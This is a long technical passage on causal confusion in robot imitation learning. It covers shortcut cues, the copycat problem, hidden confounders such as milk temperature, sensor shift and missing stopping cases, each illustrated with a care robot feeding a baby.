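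The other way is to run trials in which the engineers choose a subset of the inputs, let the policy for that subset perform the whole task, and record the total reward. With many inputs they can't try every subset (30 inputs allow more than a billion), so they fit a linear regression that gives each input a weight according to how much its presence seems to help. In later trials they choose subsets with a higher total weight more often, and at the end they keep the most probable subset.

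In MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs closed most of the gap within tens of episodes, and the method kept the true causes and dropped the previous action. Asking the expert also helped in both and took far fewer queries than DAgger, a standard method in which an expert labels the situations the learner encounters. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to do as well in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. Expert queries didn't work in the Atari games, but trial runs did, and in Pong and UpNDown they brought the policy up to the level of one that had never seen the planted symbol.

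The method needs disentangled inputs, where each one describes a separate feature of the scene. If one number mixed the bib with the display, the method couldn't leave out the bib without also losing the temperature. When de Haan and colleagues deliberately mixed the inputs in MountainCar, the reward fell from −137 to −145 after trial runs, and from −140 to −165 after expert queries. Camera images aren't disentangled, so for the Atari games they first had to train another network to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers. This reduced performance somewhat, and it may be much harder to do for a kitchen than for Pong.

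Trial runs are also a problem in care, because the robot has to try to feed somebody hot milk to learn that the bib is the wrong cue. Engineers could use a doll and a thermometer instead, but they would have to think of testing hot milk with the bib on and define a reward that penalizes burns.

### The copycat problem

In many reported cases of causal confusion, the misleading cue is the demonstrator's own previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Their example is a driver who brakes at a red light until it turns green, then accelerates. A policy that repeats the previous action would match her at every moment except when the light changes, so on the road it would never set off.

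Roboticists knew about this weakness long before it had a name. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues quote a 2006 warning by Muller and colleagues about training a robot to steer from several camera frames. The robot would predict a steering angle equal to its current rate of turn, and "the robot would simply turn in circles."

Wen and colleagues proposed that the problem arises when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily infer past actions from its recent observations. Household movements usually meet both conditions, because people move their arms smoothly and two successive frames are enough to show which way an arm is going.

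They tested this on six simulated bodies, including Hopper, the running HalfCheetah and a two-legged walker. They hid the bodies' speeds, so a policy needed at least two frames to tell how it was moving. Then they measured how well a separate network could predict each action from the nine before it. On all six tasks, the cloned policy was more predictable than the expert it had copied, and in Hopper the prediction error was about eight times smaller for the clone. The more a clone repeated itself compared with its expert, the worse it tended to perform. One walker fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some HalfCheetah policies never started to move from rest.

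The previous action helps predict the next one, so removing all trace of it would discard useful information. Wen and colleagues therefore removed only the information that the previous action does not share with the next. While the policy trains, a second network predicts the previous action from the policy's internal features and the correct next action. Training penalises the policy when this prediction is accurate. Because the second network already gets the shared information from the next action, the policy can reduce the penalty only by discarding what is specific to the previous one. The full method also limits how much information the features can carry.

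It raised the walker's average score from 592 to 1,296 (the expert scored 2,428) and HalfCheetah's from 820 to 1,250 (the expert scored 1,336). Prediction error can be a misleading measure of performance. In Hopper, a simpler version without the limit on information had about ten times the error of plain cloning when predicting the expert's next action, but earned more than twice the reward.

In the same comparison, de Haan and colleagues' method could not run on two of the six tasks, which had too many inputs, and it scored below plain cloning with two frames on the other four. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of disentangling the inputs. Their own method needs no disentangling, but it works only against a cue the engineers already suspect. It also brought no significant improvement when the inputs were images, which a home robot mostly relies on.

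### A household robot that could not start moving

A household version of the copycat problem appeared in the BEHAVIOR-1K challenge, a contest run from Stanford in which simulated robots do chores such as putting away dishes and moving Halloween decorations into storage. In *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, an engineering student at the University of Toronto describes spending six weeks training a vision-language-action model for the contest. The model took in camera images and the robot's joint state, and output motor commands.

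The model's error on held-out demonstrations kept falling, but however low it got, the robot jittered in place and occasionally jerked violently. The student concluded that the model had learned to "continue the current trajectory". The positions and speeds of the joints indicated which way the body was moving, and predicting more of the same movement closely matched the demonstrations. At the start of a chore, the robot was at rest and had no movement to continue, and the model had never learned to begin one from the camera images.

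The team fixed this by hiding the joint positions during part of the training, 60% of the time at first and less often later. When the positions were hidden, the model could reduce its error only by using the images. The student points out that the team knew which input to hide only because they had watched the robot fail.

This is a participant's account, not a controlled experiment, and the team also changed how the robot planned. The robot had been replanning at every step, and halfway through a doorway it would sometimes act as if the door were shut. When it carried out 50 actions before replanning, overall performance tripled, and success on navigation tasks rose from about 30% to 100%. The account gives no separate figure for hiding the joint positions. The final score was 1.78%. BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* lists the best entry of 2025 at about 26%, on a scale that gives credit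 for partly finished chores.

Later work on robot arms supports the diagnosis. *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (2026) finds that policies using cameras and joint state do 15.8% worse than policies using cameras alone. Joint state lets the network reduce its error quickly during training, so the network learns less from the images, which hurts performance most when the robot has to change its movement. In care, enabling conditions matter most at these changes. A policy that relies on joint state is therefore weakest at moments such as when the temperature of the milk determines whether the carer goes from holding the bottle to feeding the baby.

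It is less clear how to fix this. *The state shortcut*, a robotics developer's log, describes hiding the joint state in 80% of training examples. Removing the joint state then barely affected the resulting model's error, whereas the ordinary model's error rose from 3.94 to 24.08. With the joint state present, though, the new model's error was 8.56, about twice the ordinary model's. The developer concluded that hiding the input "kills the shortcut without teaching the replacement." A model that predicts worse can still act better, but the log also summarises a test on a real robot that points the same way. The researchers disturbed the scene partway through a task, and in 46 of 50 such trials the policy carried on as if it had succeeded. Hiding the joint state cut this to 17, but the policy's normal success rate fell from 70% to 40%.

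*When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* proposes a gentler approach that keeps the joint state but reduces its influence on training around changes of movement. According to the developer's log, this helped a two-armed robot lift a lid and pour successfully in 15 of 20 trials, up from 5.

The misleading cue can also be in the scene, as the bib is. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a task in which a robot packs a fast-food order. Every training episode began with two burgers on the table, and the operator always packed one of them first, so a single burger on the table meant that the fries came next. When the researchers varied the scene, models skipped the burger and went straight to the fries, although they had learned the movements and had clear instructions. *CofactVLA* (2026) traces a related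 fault to the imbalance between dense camera images and short written instructions, which leads models to act on the scene and neglect the instructions. As a remedy, the model also computes what it would do with the instruction blanked out, to isolate the scene's influence.

### The dispute over the cause

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that "causal confusion" is the wrong name for these failures, which they see as a form of distribution shift made worse by feedback. A driving policy learns that braking usually follows braking. If it brakes once by mistake, the mistake becomes part of its next input, so it brakes again. On this view, the policy fails because it relies on an input that predicted well in the recordings but means something different once the policy's own mistakes feed into it, not because it has misunderstood any causes.

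The argument is partly about definitions. A confounder here is an unrecorded factor that influences both sides of a relationship. De Haan and colleagues call the previous moment a confounder, but in their experiments the policy receives all the relevant information about that moment. Spencer and colleagues write that when all the variables are recorded, the action that goes with a full observation is the same whether the observation arose naturally or somebody set it up. Behaviour cloning will then find the right policy, given unlimited data that cover every situation and a model able to represent the expert. If it fails, there was too little data or the model was unsuitable.

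Spencer and colleagues also report that plain cloning does well on the usual benchmarks. With 25 demonstrations, it scored 4,605 on HalfCheetah against the expert's 4,487, and 3,258 on Hopper against the expert's 3,554. De Haan and colleagues, among others, had found cloning weak, but Spencer and colleagues got reasonable results when they repeated the experiments with stronger optimisation and different models. They take this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, which they consider too easy to show the compounding errors that occur on real robots. They accept that if the relevant causes were unobserved, cloning would fail even with unlimited data.

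What turns on the dispute is the choice of remedy. If the policy has picked the wrong cause, engineers need to intervene, by asking the expert about particular situations or by running trials with different inputs. If the trouble is feedback and limited data, a larger model and more data may be enough. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three levels of difficulty:

- In the easy case the model can represent the expert exactly, and more data solves the problem.
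- In the middle case it can't, but the expert visits every situation the robot will get into, at least occasionally. Engineers can then run the policy in a simulator, see which situations it reaches, and give more weight to the demonstrations that resemble them. This keeps the total error roughly proportional to the length of the task and not to its square.
- In the hard case there are situations the expert never visits, and somebody has to ask the expert about them.

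In the bib example, we can tell these cases apart by how many times more often the robot meets a bib together with hot milk than the carer did. If she met that combination in one feed in 1,000 and the robot meets it in one in ten, the ratio is 100, and reweighting can in principle correct for the difference. In the recordings described above, she always tied the bib on after checking the milk, so she never met the combination. The ratio is then infinite, and somebody has to go back and ask her. De Haan and colleagues would also recommend asking her, for a different reason.

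Spencer and colleagues seem right that the 2019 experiments contain no hidden confounder, and that the word "causal" can make a shortage of data sound more mysterious than it is. But their guarantee depends on data that cover every situation, and a competent carer's habits keep some combinations out of the recordings, so recording her for another year wouldn't help. It would help a great deal to record a few days on which somebody else ties the bib on early, and engineers can use the causal diagram to work out that they need those days.

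### Gaze, causal graphs and corrections on the job

More recent remedies are designed to find the right cue with less effort from the expert, or with less knowledge of which cue to suspect. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) used where people look as a hint. They recorded the eye movements of people playing 15 Atari games for 1,160 minutes and driving in a simulator for 71 minutes. From these recordings they made a map of the parts of each image that mattered to the person, and they added a term to the training loss that rewards the network for responding most strongly in those parts. The finished policy doesn't need an eye-tracker.

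When they printed the previous action on the game screen, as de Haan and colleagues had, their method scored on average 27.1% better than plain cloning, compared with 17.9% for the best earlier method in the comparison. In the driving simulator, the improvement was about 8% on both familiar and unfamiliar routes. In two games, the method still performed reasonably well when they trained it with only a fifth of the gaze data.

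The method assumes that misleading cues don't affect where the expert looks. This is plausible for a number in the corner of a game screen, which a player has no reason to look at, but much less so for a bib. The carer has to look at the bib to tie it on, so the gaze map could mark it as important just before she feeds the baby. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also say they did not design the method for the copycat problem, where the misleading cue is in the past rather than in part of the image.

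In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the earlier search over subsets of inputs to a modern robot policy. Their system, Causal-ACT, switches individual image features on and off during training, then uses trial runs to find a combination that works. In simulation, one robot arm picked up a red cube and passed it to another arm. Six other cubes always lay in the same places during training, and the researchers removed them for the test. The ordinary policy's success rate fell from 89% to 23%, although removing clutter ought to make the task easier. Causal-ACT's rate fell from 96% to 82%.

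Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that the inputs don't have to be disentangled, because the rule linking the relevant features to the action is well defined even if the features influence one another. The proof doesn't establish that a useful set of features exists. If one feature responds to both the bib and the display, switching it off still removes information about both. The search also can't be exhaustive, since each image yields 153,600 features. The trial runs still need a reward, as they did in 2019, and a reward for passing a cube is easier to write than one for feeding a baby safely.

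Varying the demonstrations worked even better in this test. When the researchers trained the ordinary policy on scenes with one to six extra cubes, in varying colours and places, it succeeded 91% of the time when tested without them. When most of the training scenes were crowded, the success rate dropped to between 34% and 61%. This fits Spencer and colleagues' view that training data must be close to the situations the policy meets in use. Varying the demonstrations also requires knowing in advance what to vary.

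In November 2026, Guo, Dong and colleagues, in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), described a shortcut that comes from the way engineers set up the training problem. They leave a large robot model unchanged and train a small network to correct it on site. When the robot is about to make a mistake, a person takes over. The small network learns the difference between the person's action $a_h$ and the large model's action $a_b$, so that adding its output $\Delta$ to $a_b$ gives the right movement. It seems natural to show the small network what the large model was going to do. But if $a_b$ is among its inputs, its error is

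$$\Delta(a_b, o) - (a_h - a_b) = \big(a_b + \Delta(a_b, o)\big) - a_h .$$

The right-hand side is the error of an ordinary cloned policy that outputs $a_b + \Delta$. For any such policy $f$, the small network can set $\Delta = f - a_b$, which cancels the large model. Guo and colleagues prove that the two training problems are identical. The small network therefore has to learn the whole task from a handful of takeovers, without help from the large model. To prevent this, they withhold $a_b$ and give the small network only the size of the large model's intended step.

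In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the large model alone succeeded in 57.5% of attempts. Adding a correction network that saw $a_b$ reduced this to 40%, and withholding $a_b$ from the network raised it to 95%. On a real robot pushing plugs into sockets, two hours of takeovers with the new method raised the success rate from 10% to 53.3%.

Guo and colleagues describe the shortcut as an exact solution that no amount of data removes, and criticise Spencer and colleagues for denying that causal confusion exists. The proof supports the first claim in a limited sense. More data will not stop the small network from cancelling the large model, because cancelling it is a valid way to reduce the error. But with enough data, a network trained on the whole task from scratch could still learn it well. The drop to 40% therefore comes from the combination of the shortcut, few takeovers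 and a small network, which is close to Spencer and colleagues' diagnosis.

If a person takes over each time the robot starts to feed the baby hot milk, a correction network that sees the large model's action may learn to cancel feeding movements in general. Withholding that action from the network removes this cue, but the bib is still in the camera images and could serve as another. Guo and colleagues note that each known instance of causal confusion has needed its own fix or repeated questions to an expert, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one instance works on another.

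## Acting without what the carer could sense

The robot that relied on the bib when feeding could have read the warmer's display instead. Many kitchens have no such display, and the carer judges the temperature by how it feels on her skin. The camera doesn't record what she feels, so the robot can't find the reason for her action in its input, however well it chooses what to attend to.

The milk's temperature is then a confounder, because it determines both whether the carer feeds the baby and whether the milk would burn the baby. She feeds only when the milk is safe, so no feeding in the recordings causes a burn. A robot that copies her feeding without sensing how hot the drops are can give the baby milk that is too hot.

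### A perfect copy of a perfect driver

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) showed that a learner can copy an optimal expert exactly and still do badly. In its example, a motorway driver decides how to accelerate partly by watching the tail light of the car in front. Drone footage of the traffic records the cars' positions and speeds, but not the light.

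To keep the arithmetic simple, every variable in the example is either 0 or 1. $Z$ stands for the positions and speeds, $L$ for the tail light, $X$ for the driver's action and $Y$ for her reward. $Z$ and $L$ are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The driver chooses $X = 1$ when $Z$ and $L$ match and $X = 0$ when they differ, which is always the right choice.

| $Z$ | $L$ | Driver's action $X$ | Reward for this action | Reward for the other action |
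|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The drone can't tell the first row from the second, or the third from the fourth. In its footage the driver therefore seems to act at random, choosing 1 half the time whatever $Z$ is. A clone trained on the footage learns to do the same. Its actions have the same frequencies as hers in every situation the drone can distinguish, but they suit the light only half the time:

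$$E[Y] = 1, \qquad E[Y \mid \text{do}(\text{clone})] = 0.5 .$$

No other rule based on $Z$ would score higher, because here $Z$ carries no information about the light. That makes the example a worst case, since real traffic would usually offer some hint.

### Hot milk on three occasions in ten

Suppose the milk is too hot 30% of the time. The carer waits when it is hot and feeds otherwise. The camera records only the shake over the wrist, which looks the same either way. Right after the shake, the robot has to choose whether to feed or wait.

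A clone that matches how often the carer takes each action feeds on 70% of occasions, regardless of the milk's temperature. It feeds hot milk on $0.3 \times 0.7 = 21\%$ of occasions and waits needlessly on $0.7 \times 0.3 = 21\%$, so it acts correctly on 58%. A clone that always picks the carer's most frequent action feeds every time.

| Policy | Feeds hot milk | Waits needlessly | Acts rightly |
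|---|---|---|---|
| Carer | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Clone that feeds on 70% of occasions | 21% | 21% | 58% |
| Clone that always feeds | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Robot that always waits | 0% | 70% | 30% |

A policy that can't sense the temperature feeds with the same probability $q$ whether or not the milk is hot. It therefore feeds hot milk on $0.3q$ of occasions and acts rightly on $0.3 + 0.4q$. Raising $q$ makes it both agree with the carer and burn the baby more often, so engineers who chose the policy with the highest agreement would choose the most dangerous one. Plain squared loss has a different fault: with feeding coded as 1 and waiting as 0, it is smallest when the policy outputs 0.7, which for a robot arm could mean moving the bottle most of the way to the baby's mouth.

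Adding more recordings doesn't change any of this. With 100 recordings, a clone's estimate of how often the carer feeds will typically be off by about five percentage points, and with 10,000 by about half a point. The estimate gets closer to 70%, but the clone still feeds hot milk on 21% of occasions. The other clone needs only enough data to show that feeding is more common than waiting.

A thermometer changes the result if engineers record its readings with the demonstrations and the robot also has one when in use. The recordings then show the carer feeding at every cool reading and waiting at every hot one. Because they include hot days, ordinary behaviour cloning can learn that rule. Even a thermometer that confuses hot with cool 5% of the time would cut hot feeds to 1.5% of occasions and needless waits to 3.5%. If the robot has the thermometer only during training, it can't apply the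 rule it learned. If engineers add the thermometer only after training, the policy hasn't learned how the carer's actions depend on the reading.

### Which experts a robot can imitate

Zhang and colleagues defined when a learner can match an expert's performance, given a causal diagram and the list of inputs the learner will have. The performance is imitable if the recordings determine a policy that produces the same distribution of outcomes as the expert in every world that fits the diagram. The policy has to work in every such world because the recordings aren't enough to tell which one is real.

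They also proved a test for it, called the π-backdoor criterion. The test uses the diagram with every arrow that leaves the action erased, so that the action has no effects. If the expert's action still gives information about the outcome after some set of the learner's available inputs is fixed, that information must come through a shared hidden cause. The expert's performance is imitable exactly when fixing some set of these inputs removes all such information, and cloning the expert from that set then works. In the bottle example, with the arrow from feeding to the baby erased, the carer's decision to feed would still indicate that the milk was cool. Fixing the temperature would remove this link, but fixing what the camera sees doesn't, so the test fails.

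A hidden reason isn't always harmful. Suppose the carer sometimes pauses before the feed because a phone rings in another room. The robot can't hear the phone, so its copied pauses come at random, but the phone doesn't affect whether the baby gets burned. The criterion allows this because it concerns only hidden causes that also influence the outcome.

It can also reject inputs that look useful. Zhang and colleagues simulated the motorway and added a car on the left, whose braking depended on the tail light and on unrecorded weather that also affected the reward. A clone that used only the front car's speed matched the expert's distribution of rewards almost exactly, with a distance of 0.0018. For a clone that also used the left-hand car's braking, the distance was 0.2937. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar simulation in which cloning from a suitable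 set of inputs matched the expert, and a method that also used some information about the reward did better than the expert.

When the test fails, a learner can still sometimes do as well as an expert who makes mistakes. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the expert succeeds 82% of the time, and so does a learner that always takes the same action. The carer in the bottle example never makes mistakes, so a robot that can't sense the temperature can't do as well as she does.

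### Clues from earlier in the recording

Events before the wrist test may hint at the milk's temperature. Suppose a quarter of bottles stay in the warmer for a long time, and 90% of those come out too hot, compared with 10% of the rest, so that the overall rate is still 30%. A clone that remembers how long the bottle was warming, and picks the carer's most frequent action for each case, would wait after the long warmings and feed after the short ones. It would wait needlessly on 2.5% of occasions and feed hot milk on 7.5%, which is far below 30% but still hardly acceptable for a baby.

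Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, give this limit a general form. If the expert's action depends on the visible state $s_t$ and on something $u_t$ that only the expert sees, the closest a learner can come, measured by squared error, is the expert's average action given the history $h_t$:

$$\pi_h(h_t) = E[\,\pi_E(s_t, u_t) \mid h_t\,].$$

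Even this average is hard to learn if something hidden from both of them disturbs the recordings. For example, a sticky joint in a remotely operated robot might push every movement sideways for a second or two. This changes both the recorded action and what the camera sees next, so a clone can learn the push as if the operator had intended it. Shao and colleagues avoid this by relying on the part of the history from before the push began, which can't contain any trace of it. Their method can recover the average action, but not the hidden fact itself. It assumes that such disturbances die out within a known number of steps and simply add to the intended action. The longer the disturbances last, the further back the method has to go, and the less informative the old history is about the present.

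The robot's own past actions are unreliable evidence. In the recordings, a bottle on its way to the baby's mouth always contains cool milk, because the carer wouldn't have moved it otherwise. A robot that starts the same movement by chance can then continue as though the milk must be cool. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls this error a self-delusion. A language model might similarly write that cheeseburgers are on the menu, then treat its own sentence as evidence that they are. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives the example of a trader who buys a stock because of private information. Her purchase is evidence that the price will rise, but a purchase by a model that imitates her isn't. Training can avoid the error if it treats the robot's actions as interventions, which aren't evidence about the milk. This makes the robot properly uncertain about the temperature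 but doesn't supply the missing information.

### Several decisions in a row

Other senses can sometimes make up for a missing one. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car without a microphone that imitates a driver who reacts to car horns. The traffic in front, behind and to the side determines whether a horn sounds, so a car with cameras on all sides can work out what the driver heard and match her score of 1. Without the side cameras, it scores 0.5 whatever it does. A robot that can't feel how warm milk is might likewise manage with a warmer whose light turns green at 37 °C.

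Their main result concerns tasks with several decisions. Suppose the carer first decides how long to warm the bottle, judging by how cold it feels from the fridge, and later decides whether to feed. The robot can't feel the cold bottle, so it may warm the milk for too long. This mistake does no lasting harm if the robot can check the milk with a thermometer and cool it before the feed. But the mistake can't be undone if the robot learns the temperature only once the baby is drinking.

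Kumor and colleagues' criterion therefore checks decisions from last to first, treating every decision after the one being checked as the robot's own. A decision passes if the robot has the information it needs, or if the robot's later decisions prevent that decision from affecting the outcome. Checking each decision separately against the expert's recordings isn't enough, because they construct a case in which every decision passes such a check, yet the expert scores 1 and no imitator can score more than 0.5. In that case, the expert's first action and a later observation both depend on a hidden fact, but the robot's first action doesn't.

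These half-marks come from examples constructed as worst cases. Kumor and colleagues also drew 10,000 random models for each of several diagrams. In the diagram where a later decision can repair an earlier one, their method's average outcome differed from the expert's by 0.04%, compared with 0.26% for a clone that used every available input. So a diagram that rules out a guarantee doesn't necessarily show that the robot will fail badly. In the bottle example, the size of the failure depends on how often the milk is hot and how badly it burns.

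These methods also have to work over long tasks. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, tested them on simulated robots in mazes, where a hidden wind disturbed both the robot and its compass. The compass reading correlated with the expert's turns in the training data, but the wind was different when the trained robots were run. Methods that ignored the hidden wind almost never reached the goal. Cloning from only the safe inputs achieved 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, 71.2% in a large one and 30.8% when a humanoid had to walk through a maze, because small errors built up. Two new algorithms that also learn from their own attempts averaged about 90%. They succeed because the robot can steer by position, joint angles and speed without the compass. After copying the carer's wrist test, a robot has no such substitute for the temperature.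 The methods also need engineers to supply the causal structure, and engineers who know that structure would probably think to use a thermometer.

### Three sets of sensors

In a demonstration, the carer, the equipment that records her, and the robot that later does the job can sense different things. Etesami and Geiger (2020), in *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift*, call these differences sensor shift. In their example, also drawn from drone footage, a driver slows down whenever the car ahead signals a lane change, but the footage doesn't show the indicator. A clone trained on that footage brakes and accelerates at random, so it sometimes accelerates just as the other car pulls out.

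If engineers know how the recording equipment responds to the hidden fact, they can sometimes work backwards to the expert's rule. Suppose a cheap heat sensor in the kitchen reads "hot" for 80% of hot bottles and for 10% of cool ones. Let $f_h$ be the share of occasions on which the carer feeds and the milk is hot, and $f_c$ the share on which she feeds and it is cool. The recordings show her feeding at a "hot" reading on 7% of occasions and at a "cool" reading on 63%, so

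$$0.8 f_h + 0.1 f_c = 0.07, \qquad 0.2 f_h + 0.9 f_c = 0.63 .$$

The only solution is $f_h = 0$ and $f_c = 0.7$, so the carer never feeds hot milk, although the raw recordings seem to show that she sometimes does. A robot with an accurate thermometer can follow her actual rule, even though nobody recorded an accurate temperature.

With an ordinary camera, both equations reduce to $f_h + f_c = 0.7$. Since the milk is hot on 30% of occasions, $f_h$ could be anything from 0 to 0.3. The same footage would fit a careful carer and one who feeds the baby whenever the milk is hot. Etesami and Geiger's algorithm returns this whole range. In their simulated driving test, the range was too wide to determine the policy, and they had to add a criterion for how a sensible driver responds to an indicator. Engineers could likewise assume that the carer doesn't scald babies, but that assumption comes from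 outside the recordings.

### When nobody can draw the diagram

The criteria of Zhang and Kumor and their colleagues require a causal diagram, which engineers may not have for a stranger's home. In *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study what is possible with much less knowledge. They still assume that the present state and action, plus fresh random influences at each step, determine what happens next. But they allow hidden factors to affect the expert's choices, and they use partial identification, which means calculating bounds on an action's consequences instead of a single figure.

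Let $P$ be how often the expert takes an action in a given state, and $\tilde R$ the average outcome when she does, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a robot always took that action in that state, its average outcome would lie between $\tilde R P$ and $\tilde R P + (1 - P)$. The lower bound assumes that the action would have gone as badly as possible whenever the expert avoided it, and the upper bound assumes that it would have gone perfectly. In the bottle example, the carer feeds on 70% of occasions and all her feeds go well, so always feeding would go well on between 70% and 100% of occasions. The true figure is 70%, the lower bound. A company that looked only at the recorded feeds would see a perfect record and might assume 100%.

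Ruan and colleagues prove that if hidden factors can affect both the outcome and what happens next, no policy is guaranteed to do as well as the expert, because for any policy there is a world that fits the recordings in which the imitator does worse. If hidden factors affect only one of the two, their algorithms train the robot against the worst case within the bounds, which sometimes yields a guarantee. The algorithms did better than plain cloning in a driving simulation where only the expert knew that the road was slippery, and in a test based on intensive-care records. They can't provide a guarantee in the bottle example, because in a single decision a hidden cause of the outcome is enough to rule one out for every policy.

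### Recording what carers feel, look at and say

The direct remedy is to record more of what the carer senses. Datasets of professional carers have begun to do this, though not yet for heat. *CRAB-H* (2026) describes SONAR, a dataset with 61.7 hours of recordings from motion sensors worn by 14 professional caregivers during 23 nursing-home activities. These sensors would register that an arm shook twice, but not that it was holding a bottle.

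*OpenRoboCare* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is much richer. It records 21 occupational therapists, 19 of them final-year students, bathing, dressing, toileting, grooming and moving two life-size manikins. The 19.8 hours of data cover 15 tasks. Depth cameras filmed each session, a motion-capture system tracked the bodies, and glasses recorded where the therapists looked. Each manikin wore 44 pressure sensors, and the therapists described their actions aloud.

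The pressure data show how hard therapists pressed, which video can hardly capture. Bathing typically involved light contacts of about 0.1 to 2 newtons, while turning or repositioning the body could take more than 20 or 30. The gaze data show that therapists looked at a body part about two seconds before touching it. A robot could learn from these data how hard to press and where to look next.

The dataset still leaves out many of the reasons a carer acts. It lists no temperatures, and Liang and colleagues excluded feeding because it needs different skills. The pressure sensors were on the manikins, so they measured the pressure a patient's skin would receive, not what the therapist's fingers felt. A manikin also can't wince, push back or say that its hip hurts, so the recordings never show a therapist changing course in response. Liang and colleagues name the focus on passive patients as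 a limitation and plan to include people who can take part in their own care.

The data contain clues to some hidden causes. Therapists who had to put a bedpan under the 68 kg male manikin rolled it onto its side because this took less effort than lifting its hips. The female manikin weighed only 17 kg. The two look different on camera, so a clone could use the right technique for each without sensing weight, but it might use the wrong one for a light man.

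Speech is probably the most useful addition. When a carer says "still too hot", engineers can label the recording with what she felt and learn that temperature was the missing cause. In OpenRoboCare, though, the therapists said what they were doing, not necessarily why. Liang and colleagues worked out many of the reasons later with an experienced therapist, such as turning a patient gradually to avoid dizziness. The sound that Moorman and colleagues plan to record could also leave out the reasons. And none of these recordings will help a robot in use unless it can find out the same fact for itself, since the carer won't be there to say that the milk is hot.

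### Robots that can sense heat

Several groups have begun giving robots a sense of temperature. *ThermoAct* (2026) adds a thermal camera to a vision-language-action model for jobs such as fetching a cold can of Coke or switching off a hot hair straightener. In *Safe-Night VLA*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a test close to the bottle example. A robot arm faced two identical bottles, one with water at about 60 °C and one at about 20 °C, and had to pick up the hot or the cold one on request. An ordinary camera can't tell them apart. The thermal camera was present both in the 200 demonstrations for this task and when the robot performed it, as the thermometer argument requires.

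Their thermal images show relative heat in false colours and are not calibrated in degrees. This is enough to tell which of two bottles is hotter, but a carer with one bottle needs to know whether it is too hot. If the bottle and its surroundings give off the same amount of heat radiation, the images show no difference between them.

A robot may also have the right sensor and use it badly. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermo-VLA*, collected 1,307 demonstrations on a two-armed humanoid and compared ways of feeding thermal images into the robot's model. In one task, the robot had to remove the cage with a dead mouse, simulated by an object that gave off no heat. When they added the thermal image as just another picture, the robot succeeded in 55% of 20 trials and sometimes went for the warm object instead. With their own design, which splits the image into maps of hot and cold areas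 and weights each according to the instruction, it succeeded every time. But even with this design, the robot succeeded only 58% of the time when it had to tell iced, cool and hot coffee apart and add sugar to the right one.

But on tasks where temperature didn't matter, adding the thermal picture lowered the original model's success rate from 93% to 85% when it chose a bottle by position, and from 84% to 71% when it chose an object by type. Chen, Luo and colleagues' own design had smaller losses. They suggest those losses may have occurred because thermal images, unlike ordinary pictures, haven't been used in large-scale training.

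For milk, a contact thermometer in the robot's wrist, where the drops would land, would be simpler than a camera. The demonstrations would need the same temperature readings, so the carer would have to wear a thermometer on her wrist while the camera films her.

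## Acting when the carer would have stopped

Suppose the engineers give the carer and the robot identical wrist thermometers and film 500 feeds. Every reading falls between 36 and 38 °C, and the carer feeds the baby every time. The robot now has the right sensor, but nothing in its data shows that feeding depends on the reading.

The recordings contain no stopping cases, which are demonstrations where the enabling condition fails and the carer waits, refuses or does something else. Their absence doesn't show that hot milk is too rare to matter. If one bottle in 167 were too hot, 500 bottles in a row would still all be cool enough about 5% of the time, and a baby who drinks six bottles a day would get a hot one about once a month.

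### A decision that never varies

Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, use information theory to explain why such recordings teach so little. Let $D$ be the decision, $E$ the evidence that ought to determine it, and $S$ a shortcut, an easily read cue that predicts the right action in training and fails elsewhere. The entropy $H(D)$ measures in bits how uncertain the decision is before the policy looks at anything. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit and a foregone conclusion has none. The mutual information $I(D;E)$ is the average amount by which seeing the evidence reduces that uncertainty. For a policy that already uses the shortcut, the evidence adds only

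$$I(D;E \mid S) = I(D;E) - R, \qquad R = I(D;S) + I(D;E) - I(D;S,E),$$

where $R$ is the redundancy, the information about the decision that the shortcut duplicates. If the left-hand side is zero, a policy can't reduce its training error by attending to the evidence.

The bib and the temperature display were highly redundant. The milk was too hot on one day in ten, so the display carried about 0.47 bits of information about whether the carer would feed. But she tied the bib on only after checking the milk, so the bib carried the same information and the display added nothing. Liu and colleagues call this collinearity.

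The 500 feeds have a different fault, which they call degeneracy. The carer always feeds, so $H(D) = 0$. Evidence can't remove uncertainty that doesn't exist, so $I(D;E) \le H(D) = 0$, and attending to the temperature gains the policy nothing. This is true with or without a bib. If the carer had stopped in ten of the 500 recordings (2%), the entropy would be

$$H(D) = -0.02\log_2 0.02 - 0.98\log_2 0.98 \approx 0.14 ,$$

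so the thermometer could contribute at most about 0.14 bits per decision.

| Stopping cases in 500 recordings | Most the thermometer can add per decision |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 0.02 bits |
| 10 | 0.14 bits |
| 50 | 0.47 bits |
| 250 | 1 bit |

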